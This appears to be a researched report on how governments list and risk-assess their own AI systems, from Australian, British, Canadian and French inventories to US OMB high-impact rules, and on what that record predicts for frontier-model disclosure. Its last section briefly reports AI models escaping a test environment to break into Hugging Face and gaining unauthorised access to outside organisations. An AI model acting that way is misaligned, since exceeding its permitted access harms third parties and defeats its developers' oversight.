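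The web search found possible systems in every type of council, including rural ones. The survey had given a false impression of rural councils, because only three of the 16 had replied and none of those three reported a system.

But only 12% to 18% of the systems in the survey matched anything the search had found. Agencies may never have publicised the rest, or may have described them in other words. The figure is a range because it was not always clear what counted as a match. For instance, the education department reported a system that predicts pupils' attendance. The search had found one that records absences and sends translated notices to parents, but it had a different name and made no predictions. These could be two parts of one system or two separate systems.

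### Estimating a total from two lists

When two lists do overlap, the size of the overlap can indicate how many systems are on neither. Suppose a government's register has 60 systems, researchers working separately find 40, and 12 systems are on both lists. (These numbers are invented.) The register therefore contains 12 of the researchers' 40 systems, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all the systems in use, the total must be 60 ÷ 0.30 = 200. The usual shortcut is to multiply the two lists and divide by the overlap:

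60 × 40 / 12 = 200

Together the two lists contain 88 different systems (60 + 40 − 12), so about 112 would be on neither. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking the fish in a first catch and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch.

The estimate is rough because there are so few matches. Two fewer matches would raise it to 240, and two more would lower it to about 171.

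A more serious problem is that the method assumes that being on one list makes a system no more likely to be on the other. This assumption fails because famous systems are more likely to be on both. Suppose there are 200 systems, 40 of them famous. The register includes 30 famous systems and 30 obscure ones, and the researchers find 24 famous and 16 obscure. If chance alone decides which systems of each kind get onto each list, we should expect 18 famous systems on both lists (40 × 30/40 × 24/40) and three obscure ones (160 × 30/160 × 16/160). With 21 matches, the formula gives about 114 systems instead of 200. The register would then appear to cover more than half of all systems, when it actually covers 30%.

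Campaigners can cause the opposite error. If they look mainly for systems that the government left out, their search method will make the overlap small and the estimate too high.

The estimate is also distorted if the two lists define a system differently. New South Wales registers births through an online service that runs on a larger database called LifeLink. Officials differed on whether the system to report was the database or the online service. If one list had an entry for LifeLink and the other had separate entries for births, deaths and marriages, a researcher might find no match. Missing four of the 12 matches in the first example would push the estimate from 200 to 300. The two lists also have to cover the same period, since a program that an agency retired in 2019 cannot appear on a list of current systems.

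The New South Wales lists fail most of these conditions. If we treat the 530 highly relevant uses as the second list, a match rate of 12% to 18% implies about 2,900 to 4,400 systems. That range is not a usable estimate, because the web search included old projects, proposals and internal tools that the survey had excluded. Weatherall and colleagues, who describe their work as "a mapping, not a counting", made no such calculation.

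Comparing an inventory with an outside list can prove that a particular system is missing, and it requires none of these assumptions. When Stanford researchers compared US inventories with an older study, they could name agencies that had used AI but published no inventory. For most purposes this is more useful than an estimated total, because officials can act on a specific omission.

### The British and Canadian lists

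The Public Law Project, a small British charity that works on access to justice, launched its register of automated government tools on 9 February 2023. The register began with 41 tools and had 55 by that October, according to the charity's publication *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023). The tools helped officials make decisions about subjects including policing, benefits and immigration. The government's own collection still had only six records in May 2024, and it left out many sensitive tools that the charity had found. The two counts can't be used to calculate the official collection's coverage, because publishing official records was voluntary until February 2024 and the charity's list also included Ministry of Defence tools.

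Officials eventually relented and confirmed that they would soon name the tools that campaigners had challenged, according to a Guardian report quoted by Shawn Mach, an administrator of the online forum rightsnet. Government bodies had used the technology for purposes such as detecting sham marriages and finding fraud and error in benefit claims.

Canadian researchers used the same name, Tracking Automated Government, for the list they launched in April 2024. Toronto Metropolitan University's *New Research Reveals AI in Nearly 300 Canadian Federal Government Projects* (2024) credits the list to Joanna Redden and four colleagues. Redden spent two years assembling it from news reports, documents tabled in parliament and access-to-information requests, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. The list had 303 tools, 95% of them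 used by federal agencies. The government had published 18 impact assessments at the time.

When asked about the gap, the government replied that its assessments are for systems that directly affect people or businesses, and that many uses of AI don't. This is a fair explanation for some of the list, such as software that spots marine mammals in aerial photographs and a tool that tracks invasive plants, but it doesn't show how many of the other tools should have been assessed.

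Redden's list also shows how quickly such information goes out of date. The defence department used AI to shortlist and assess job candidates until March 2021. The public health agency had abandoned a project that searched social media for warning signs of suicide, while two visa-sorting pilots from 2018 had become permanent. In other cases, reporters could not establish what had happened. The border agency had told parliament that it was developing software to find guns in X-rays of the post, but refused to give an update because details might help people evade it. The foreign ministry did not answer a question about its experiment with AI-written briefing notes. Counting all 303 tools as working systems would therefore overstate the government's use of AI.

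The list may have influenced the government's decision to publish its own register. In 2025 the government promised in its AI strategy to make a public register a priority, according to Global News, which mentioned Redden's work as an earlier attempt. The government published the register that November. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat said it would consult the public on the register in 2026, and that departments would then update it regularly.

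Applying the two-list formula to Redden's list and the official register would underestimate the total, because both drew on parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. Whether someone had once asked about a system in parliament could easily affect whether it appeared on both lists or neither, which would make the overlap too large.

### France's publication duty

France's Digital Republic law of 7 October 2016, which predates all of these lists, requires public bodies to publish the rules behind the main algorithms they use in decisions about individuals. *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), by the Defender of Rights, the official who protects the rights of people using French public services, explains that the law's duties apply whether the algorithm makes the decision or only helps an official make it. Each body has to explain its own algorithms, so someone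 still has to collect these explanations to produce a national list.

In June 2019, a student group at the national school of administration (ENA) found that agencies had yet to take up their new obligations. The government's digital directorate (DINUM) had commissioned the group's report, *Ethique et responsabilité des algorithmes publics* (2019). In December 2021, DINUM promised to inventory public algorithms by the end of 2022. Its *Réaliser l'inventaire des algorithmes publics* (2021) acknowledged that agencies and the public had only a partial view of the systems in use.

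In November 2024 three researchers founded the Observatoire des algorithmes publics, an unfunded association that compiles its own inventory. One of them, Soizic Pénicaud, told a parliamentary inquiry on 17 March 2026 that seventy volunteers had contributed to the 2025 edition, which listed 120 systems (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 5*, 2026). She contrasted this with almost 1,400 in the Dutch register. As with the Dutch towns' counts, the difference probably reflects the effort put into counting more than the number of systems in use.

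When the volunteers cannot find a fact about a system, they record it as unpublished, so that the gaps can be counted. They found budget information for only 14 of the 120 systems, mostly in reports by the national audit office and applications for public funding. The observatory does not audit algorithms. Pénicaud told the inquiry that it does not aim to be exhaustive, because documenting these systems is the government's job.

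Pénicaud also told MPs that the 2016 law provides no penalty for agencies that fail to comply. The dispute over Parcoursup, the platform that has matched students to university places since 2018, shows how hard it can be to enforce openness by other means. The commission that rules on access to public documents favoured publishing Parcoursup's algorithm, but the administration refused on security grounds and a court sided with it. Pénicaud thought the British approach of fixing weaknesses in the code was better than keeping the code secret. That may work for software flaws, but an agency could reasonably want time to fix them before it publishes.

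The observatory counts any system that even partly automates an action or a result. The official guidance in Etalab's *Expliquer les algorithmes publics* (2023) is broader, and its definition of an algorithm includes a scoring grid on paper. Both definitions cover the program the family benefits fund uses to choose which claimants to investigate. It relies on logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for turning facts about a claimant into a probability. Pénicaud warned that attention to generative AI was drawing scrutiny away from simple systems like this one, which can seriously affect people.

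Pénicaud told the MPs that agencies often publish least about the most critical systems. The volunteers work mainly from published sources and what researchers, journalists and other associations can tell them, so their inventory is likely to be weakest on those systems.

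## How US federal agencies assessed their riskiest AI, 2024 to 2026

US federal agencies decide which of their own listed AI systems are risky enough to need safeguards, under rules from OMB. In March 2024, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by OMB's director (Young, 2024), gave agencies until 1 December to apply minimum practices to AI that affected people's rights or safety. Agencies had to stop using any such AI that fell short, but they could ask OMB for an extension of up to one year for a particular use. According to FedScoop, Eric Hysen, an official at the Department of Homeland Security, approved each affected use there without waiving any of the practices, and OMB granted short extensions for five of those uses.

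Four months after that deadline, OMB's new director replaced the rules with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The new memo merged the two categories of risky AI into one, "high-impact AI", and gave agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to put a shorter set of minimum practices in place. Neither memo covers AI in national security systems, and the intelligence agencies do not have to follow the practices.

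### What counts as high-impact

| | March 2024 memo | April 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Rights-impacting AI and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
| Definition | The output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects or, for safety, directly produces an action | The output is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects |
| AI presumed to qualify | AI that would "control or significantly influence" a listed activity | AI that is a principal basis for a decision in a listed category |
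| Who can overturn the presumption | The agency's chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| Reporting that decision to OMB | Within 30 days | On request |

Both memos define risky AI as AI that is "the principal basis" for outcomes. The 2024 memo also had broader wording, covering AI that controls or significantly influences outcomes, but it applied only to the lists of uses that OMB presumed to be risky. Those lists mattered because an agency had to argue that a listed use was not risky if it wanted to treat it that way. Brookings is therefore only partly right to describe the change as a switch from the broader wording to the principal-basis test.

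Suppose an immigration officer is deciding how closely to supervise someone with a pending case. The officer has an interview report, the person's address history and a program's score, from 1 to 5, for how likely the person is to disappear. If high scores usually lead to closer supervision, the score significantly influences the outcome. Under the 2024 memo, the agency would have had to treat the program as risky unless its chief AI officer personally decided otherwise. Under the 2025 memo, a less senior official can write that the interview and the addresses were the main grounds for the decision.

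The memo's wording should limit that argument, because it refers to "a principal basis", so a decision can have several and the score could be one of them. Vought also specifies that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. The 2025 list has 15 categories, including medical diagnosis, facial recognition by police, detecting fraud in government services and screening job applicants.

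### What agencies must do about it

For each high-impact use, an agency must now:

1. test the AI before using it, by querying it and checking the answers if the supplier withholds the code
2. complete an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs and possible effects
3. monitor it for faults and harm
4. train the staff who operate it
5. provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
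6. give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
7. let users and the public send in feedback, where appropriate

Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review the impact assessment, and a named official must sign it to accept the risk. In 2024 Young had gone further, telling agencies not to use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks.

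Vought also dropped the requirements that agencies tell people when AI led to a decision against them, such as a refused benefit, and let them choose a human alternative. Dropping the notice weakens the appeals process, since people who don't know that a program flagged them have little reason to ask for a review. Agencies also no longer have to test whether a system performs worse for some demographic groups, although the impact assessment must describe any plans to prevent unlawful discrimination.

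If a high-impact use does not meet the requirements, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. There are three ways to avoid this:

- **Waiver:** The chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year.
- **Pilot:** A trial is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable.
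- **New label:** An official can decide that the use is not high-impact after all.

Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver and each decision to overturn the presumption. But a decision to overturn the presumption needs no yearly renewal and removes all seven duties at once, so an agency short of time has good reason to prefer it to a waiver.

### How many uses agencies flagged

In 2024 agencies flagged 351 uses as rights- or safety-impacting, or 16.5% of the inventory. In 2025 they labelled 445 as high-impact, or 12.3%. Part of the fall in the share comes from NASA's newly listed research projects, almost none of which were high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would have been about 14%.

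Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries between 2024 and 2025 to track individual uses. Agencies had given 207 of these a risk label in 2024, and 175 kept it in 2025 while 32 lost it. Another eight gained one, including uses in health care billing and diagnosis. Most of the labels that Brookings could track therefore remained after the rules changed. It could not match the other 144 uses flagged in 2024, so the share of the original 351 that kept a label could be anywhere from 50% to 91%.

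Agencies justified more than half of the 32 downgrades by saying that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the downgraded uses included machine learning that helps FBI field offices sort threats by urgency. The principal-basis test can miss the risk in a use like this. If the program wrongly ranks a real threat near the bottom, agents may get to it too late, even though nobody is arrested because of the ranking alone.

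Agencies also reported 110 uses in categories OMB presumes to be high-impact that they had judged not to be, about one for every four uses they did label high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that many agencies had relied on the principal-basis test, which she called "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said the test could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

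Friedler's question is easier to answer, but using it would bring in many harmless tools, such as a program that finds the right form in a claimant's file. Canada's directive can cover AI that merely assists a decision because the lowest of its four levels carries few duties. OMB's rules require either all seven practices for a use or none, so a broader test would add a lot of paperwork for minor tools unless OMB also created a lighter set of duties.

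Brookings found that even among the deployed uses that agencies did label high-impact, more than 85% lacked some of the required information about safeguards. A blank field does not prove that a safeguard was missing, and agencies began publishing these inventories in January 2026, when they still had more than two months to finish the work.

### The April 2026 deadline

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done by 3 April. The article describes 15 of them:

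| Agency | What it reported or published |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to "pre-deployment" |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, which removes personal information from documents; said it had paused or ended anything that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no independent review |
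| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory without risk levels; said it had not had to end any use |
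| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Had identified no high-impact uses |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Did not reply and had published no update |

Veterans Affairs did the most work and has more high-impact uses than any other agency. Its 90 uses include AI that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. Labor's answer is harder to check because its previous inventory did not give risk levels, so outsiders could not tell which uses it had paused or whether any had been important.

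The Energy Department's new labels may well be correct. Both uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot at a national laboratory, and an office assistant is not normally a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights or safety. But the department did not answer FedScoop's questions, and it changed the labels in the same month that the old ones would have started to require work.

The only waiver that FedScoop described was also at Energy. It waived independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had labelled the tool not high-impact, so it did not need a waiver. So far, new labels have been a better sign of how well the rules are working than waivers, which Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said were worth watching for that purpose.

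The agencies that had not replied run some of the most sensitive systems. FedAgent reported in *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* that the FBI had nine high-impact uses, including facial recognition, and had not completed the required impact assessments. At Homeland Security, immigration agents were using Mobile Fortify, an app that checks photographs of faces against a database. FedScoop reported that, according to the department's January inventory, it was still working on the app's impact assessment and had not yet identified the app's potential effects.

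Homeland Security had a partial excuse, since a government shutdown had limited its operations for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings rejected that excuse because officials had known the deadline for a year. Anex-Ries added that agencies had been preparing for similar requirements since March 2024. The memo requires agencies to document their compliance for OMB, but it contains no penalty for missing the deadline and leaves each agency to switch off its own tools.

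### What Homeland Security published in July

The department updated its inventory in July 2026, more than three months late. The update listed more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages, and most of the safeguard fields were now filled in. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reviewed the changes. Anex-Ries asked what had happened between April and July with the tools whose fields had been empty. If those tools lacked the safeguards during those months, the department should have switched them off.

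The department downgraded some of its high-impact uses, including the Consular Consolidated Database, which helps immigration officers screen visa applicants and uses facial recognition to detect fraud. The department explained that the database works as an advanced search function and is not a principal basis for any decision, an explanation that people can at least read and dispute. Customs and Border Protection gave no reason for downgrading its Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity tool, and it deleted the safeguard information it had published. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, thought this entry might be the most troubling of all.

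Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader back to the pilot stage, although the inventory showed it had been operational since September 2025. Pilots are exempt, and ICE removed every safeguard field from the entry, all of which had read "in-progress". A tool can return to a limited trial, but ICE did not explain the change or describe any limits.

Other changes made the inventory more accurate. ICE disclosed that a translation tool it uses in immigration interviews had been operating since June 2025, though the previous inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact and described its safeguards, but marked the appeals requirement as not applicable. Bowman objected that a mistake by the tool could lead to someone being refused travel or detained.

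The department also retired four uses, three of which were high-impact:

- **Hurricane Score:** ICE had used it since February 2019 to rate people from 1 to 5 on how likely they were to evade detection while their cases were pending.
- **Résumé screening:** ICE had used this AI tool only since January 2026.
- **FLIR 280 HD:** The Coast Guard had used it to spot people in distress in the water.

Retiring the Hurricane Score is the largest change in the update because it ended seven years of scoring people. The department did not say whether it retired the score because of the new rules. Wirtschafter guessed that the score had not worked as ICE intended. The loss of the Coast Guard's tool is not clearly an improvement either, unless something else now does the same job.

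### The Small Business Administration

The Small Business Administration (SBA) lends to small firms and helps them win government contracts. It had no trouble meeting the April deadline because it had not identified any high-impact AI. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, an audit published in May 2026, shows that this answer was unreliable.

In 2021 the agency began using machine learning to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programs. It published no inventory for 2021, 2022 or 2023, because officials believed they had nothing to report. They had looked for AI only within the office of the chief information officer, and the fraud tool was evidently outside it. In 2024 the agency introduced a form for collecting AI uses from every office and compiled an internal list of 21. It promised on its website to publish an inventory by December 2024, but never did. Officials could not tell GAO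 why, because the staff responsible had left and nobody had documented the key decisions.

In March 2025 the Small Business Administration (SBA) paused all its AI while new managers reviewed it. Its chief information officer changed several times in the early months of the second Trump administration, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. The agency finally published its first inventory, with seven uses, on 12 March 2026. Because all seven were at an early stage, officials said the pause still applied. GAO recommended written procedures and clear responsibilities for the inventory, and the agency agreed.

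On 28 September the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, published an advisory about a pilot that was missing from the new inventory. The pilot looks for fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general believed that it met OMB's definition of high-impact AI, but managers said it did not, "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent". FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), which quotes the advisory, links the pilot to a $300,000 contract that the agency signed with the software company Palantir in January. That date may help explain why the pilot was not in an inventory for 2025.

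Both sides could be applying the same test to different decisions. Suppose a model checks 100,000 old loans and flags 2,000, and investigators open files only on those. The flag is the main reason for each investigation, but when an investigator later suspends a borrower, the main reason may be a forged payroll record in the file. A manager who looks only at suspensions can conclude in good faith that the model is not a principal basis for them. But the choice of whom to investigate matters a great deal to the other 98,000 borrowers and to any innocent people among the 2,000.

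The inspector general has the better argument because OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes the "detection of fraudulent use or attempted use of government services", which covers the flagging as well as any penalty that may follow. The managers could have accepted the high-impact label and still avoided most of the work by having the pilot certified as small and temporary, which would have left a record that someone had considered the risk.

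In July, the agency expanded its use of Palantir's software, which made it harder to call the work small. By then it had suspended more than 150,000 borrowers over about $10 billion in suspected fraud, according to Smith (2026), in *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud*. That averages roughly $67,000 per borrower. Some of these suspensions may not have involved the software, but they show how much can depend on a fraud flag.

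The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, which included creating a process for recording every use of AI and a better way to identify high-impact ones. In May a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would require the agency to report on its AI every year (FedScoop). The agency was already required to report every year but had failed to do so for four years in a row.

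### The argument over hiring

The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, thought agencies were applying the high-impact label too often. On 27 August 2026 its director advised them that several common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact, including drafting job announcements, checking files before a job offer, analysing past hiring and helping officials evaluate applicants (Kupor, 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*). The last is the most contentious, because OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes "pre-employment screening".

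Starr, the office's chief information officer, explained the complaint in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. Hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. Agencies were being "overly cautious", and Starr thought their incentives were partly to blame. A personnel officer who tries AI risks being accused of misusing it, while other people get the benefits of faster hiring. An official who fears blame may therefore choose a high risk label and then not use the AI at all, which is the opposite of the usual worry that agencies choose low labels.

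Kupor accepts that human oversight alone does not exempt a use of AI. He argues that the source of the justification for the decision matters. If an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result, in his view that review justifies the decision, and the AI's output is not a principal basis for it.

The memo applies this reasoning to specific tasks:

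| Task | Generally not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Checking résumés against minimum qualifications | The official reviews the whole application and would reach the same result from the original documents | Officials approve the AI's output without reviewing the documents |
| Recommending whom to reject or refer | The official's reasons refer to evidence in the application | The official merely restates the AI's reasons |
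| Scoring or ranking candidates | An official can trace each score to the agreed criteria and the candidate's answers | Nobody can trace how the AI reached the score |

Agencies must also verify that AI does not interfere with veterans' preference, accessibility or applicants' existing ways to challenge a decision. These conditions are stricter than readers of headlines about the memo might expect, and an agency that followed them would catch many mistakes. The memo is only the personnel office's interpretation, developed in consultation with OMB, and each agency remains responsible for its own labels.

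In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Anex-Ries welcomed the memo's clear instructions but objected to its conclusion about evaluating applicants. He argued that an AI tool that summarises candidates and makes recommendations will probably strongly influence who gets the job, yet the agency would not have to test it or assess its impact first. He pointed out that the high-impact label does not ban a tool and only requires sensible safeguards. Kupor makes the same point, which weakens the case for avoiding the label.

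Kupor's conditions also work against the purpose of the memo. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and an official needs 15 minutes to read each application properly, or 100 hours in total. Reading a two-minute AI summary of each would take about 13 hours. If the official reads both the applications and the summaries, the agency saves little or no reading time. If the official reads only the summaries, the agency saves about 87 hours, but by Kupor's reasoning the tool is then high-impact.

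As a middle course between these two extremes, the memo calls for agencies to check a sample and establish that the AI is accurate enough "to support the official's reliance" on it. That is a reasonable way to manage a useful tool. But an official who relies on a summary because a sample was accurate is not independently reviewing each application, so this condition fits poorly with the rest of the argument.

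It is also hard to know whether an official "would reach the same result" without the AI. Someone who has just read that a candidate lacks the required experience may be more inclined to read the résumé that way. The 2024 rules required agencies to train staff to resist this automation bias, but the 2025 rules do not mention it. An agency could test for the bias by having one group of officials assess a sample of applications without the AI's output and another group assess the same applications with it. If the second group's decisions moved towards the AI's recommendations, the AI would be supplying part of the justification, even if the paperwork said otherwise. Kupor's office plans to cover AI-assisted steps when it reviews how agencies assess applicants, which would be a good opportunity to run that comparison.

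## What the record predicts for oversight of more capable AI

The program that summarises job applications for a hiring official may well run on a general-purpose AI model that its developer also sells to banks, hospitals and private individuals. The most capable of these models at a given time, known as frontier models, come mostly from private companies, and governments have begun to write disclosure rules for those companies too. Experience with government systems since 2017 suggests five predictions about how the new rules will work:

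1. If a definition has a threshold, organisations will find reasons to place their systems below it, as US agencies did when they relabelled some high-impact uses.
2. Lists that organisations compile about themselves will miss systems. Only 5% of the AI systems that Dutch central government bodies reported to auditors were in the national register.
3. Assessments will arrive after the system is already in use.
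4. Regulators will have too few staff to check what they receive.
5. Coverage will improve if disclosure is compulsory, a central team pursues it and outsiders audit it. The UK's collection went from six records to 125 in about two years, once departments had to contribute and central staff chased them.

Four sets of rules allow an early test of these predictions. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Steptoe. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, cover large frontier developers. The compliance vendor GLACIS (2026) gives the New York law's revenue threshold and start date. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, asked officials to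 design a voluntary scheme.

| Rules | Who or what they cover | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce risks | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents to the state | January 2026 |
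| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue of at least $500 million | Safety and reporting requirements | January 2027 |
| US executive order | Models whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold | None; developers may give the government up to 30 days' early access | Framework finished August 2026 |

### Thresholds in numbers and in words

A count of operations is harder to dispute than a phrase like "principal basis", but a company near the threshold can still get under it by training for slightly less time or changing an assumption in its estimate. Suppose a company trains a model for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) on 10,000 chips, each completing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The total is about 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the EU threshold of 10²⁵. If the company stops two days early, the total falls to 0.97 × 10²⁵. If it instead assumes that its chips ran 5%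 slower, the total falls to 0.99 × 10²⁵ without any change to the model.

So developers can relabel a model to avoid the threshold only if its training compute is close to 10²⁵ floating-point operations. By 2025 the largest training runs used several times that amount, too much for rounding to bring them under it. The AI Act also lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. In a US agency, by contrast, one of the agency's own officials signs the exemption.

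The number has a different weakness: it goes out of date. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the computing power used to train notable models doubles about every five months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 17 months, so a fixed threshold soon covers models that are no longer near the frontier. A developer with better methods may also produce a model with dangerous abilities from a training run below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model individually, but it first has to learn that the model exists.

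The US executive order avoids this problem by basing its threshold on what a model can do. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using tests of hacking ability. A developer cannot avoid the threshold by relabeling a model, but it can decline to submit one. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that both the tests and the thresholds were classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether a released model meets the threshold.

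Private companies have already had to decide whether their tools meet a threshold set in words. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers AI and statistical tools that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote. An employer must get an independent bias audit of the tool every year, post a summary, and tell candidates about the tool. But the law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule people.

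If an employer gives an AI score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision, an interview 30% and a written test 30%, New York City's law covers the tool. If the employer changes the weights to 34% for the score, 36% for the interview and 30% for the test, the law no longer applies because the score doesn't have the largest weight, although it still decides many close cases. Researchers at Cornell University checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). The other 373 may have broken the law, had no such tool, or judged that theirs fell outside the definition. *Null Compliance* (2024) concludes that researchers cannot know whether the law reduces discrimination or increases it.

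The first prediction therefore applies only partly to frontier AI rules. It applies poorly where the threshold is a large number and a regulator rules on exceptions, but it would apply well if legislators used phrases such as "materially contributes to a catastrophic risk" and left each company to interpret them.

### What companies leave out

The most common failure in government inventories, a system that outsiders had never heard of, is much less likely for a frontier model on public sale, because the company advertises it. According to the European Commission, the AI Act also obliges a company to tell the Commission about such a model once it realises that it is building one.

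The gaps are in what developers disclose about models that are publicly known to exist. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about matters such as training data, testing and use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect tougher questions and a different set of companies. But the questions don't explain the wide range of scores in 2025, since all the companies faced the same ones. Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, so at least one developer could disclose nearly everything the index covers.

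*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found a similar pattern among 30 leading AI agents, which it documented from public information and correspondence with developers. For 25 of them, it found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 it found no information about testing by outsiders. Developers may have run tests without publishing the results, but a customer, such as a benefits agency, has to buy the agent without seeing them.

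Incidents are even easier to leave out. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). OpenAI did publish the post, but a regulator that learns of incidents this way depends on each company's willingness to disclose embarrassing incidents, as the Australian ombudsman and California's technology department depended on agencies.

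### Late assessments, late powers

US agencies were using many high-impact tools while the safeguard fields in their inventories were still blank. Frontier developers have usually been quicker, publishing test results when they launch a model. SB 53 makes this a legal duty by requiring the report at release. A company must therefore finish its report before it can launch, whereas an agency already using a tool every day loses little by leaving the form for another month.

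A report due at release, however, does not cover harm that occurs earlier. In the Hugging Face case, an agent escaped from its testing environment. A recent Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations over the summer, according to Euronews and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Testing a sufficiently capable agent is itself a kind of use, so the test needs its own assessment beforehand.

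European enforcement also began only after the Hugging Face break-in. Developers had to follow the rules from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It acted within about three weeks of gaining these powers, which is fast for a new regulator, and the one-year delay before enforcement was a deliberate grace period. Still, some experts dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, probably because most of its duties concern models on the EU market, and a company may be testing a model it has not yet put on any market.

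In the United States, the practice seems to have begun before the rules were ready. The government's earliest message telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have a model before its release is dated 25 June 2026, five weeks before the framework's date of 31 July.

### Who checks the disclosures

Audits by New York State's comptroller had already found gaps in New York City's lists of its own systems. Another audit, published in December 2025, examined how the city enforced Local Law 144 on employers in the two years to June 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies that had posted bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations.

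These 17 are potential violations, and some companies may have had more than one, so the finding does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. (Both work for a consultancy that helps employers with such audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.) Even if half of the 17 turned out not to be violations, the city had missed most of the rest. It had also chosen the easiest companies to check, since the 32 came from lists by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union of employers that had published something.

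For everyone else, the city relied on complaints. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer instead. The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but with most calls not getting through, it would have seen little evidence even if non-compliance had been widespread.

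Limited resources, which the department blamed, are only part of the explanation. The department also had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. It agreed to carry out ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including regular consultation with the technology office. It refused to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had given it.

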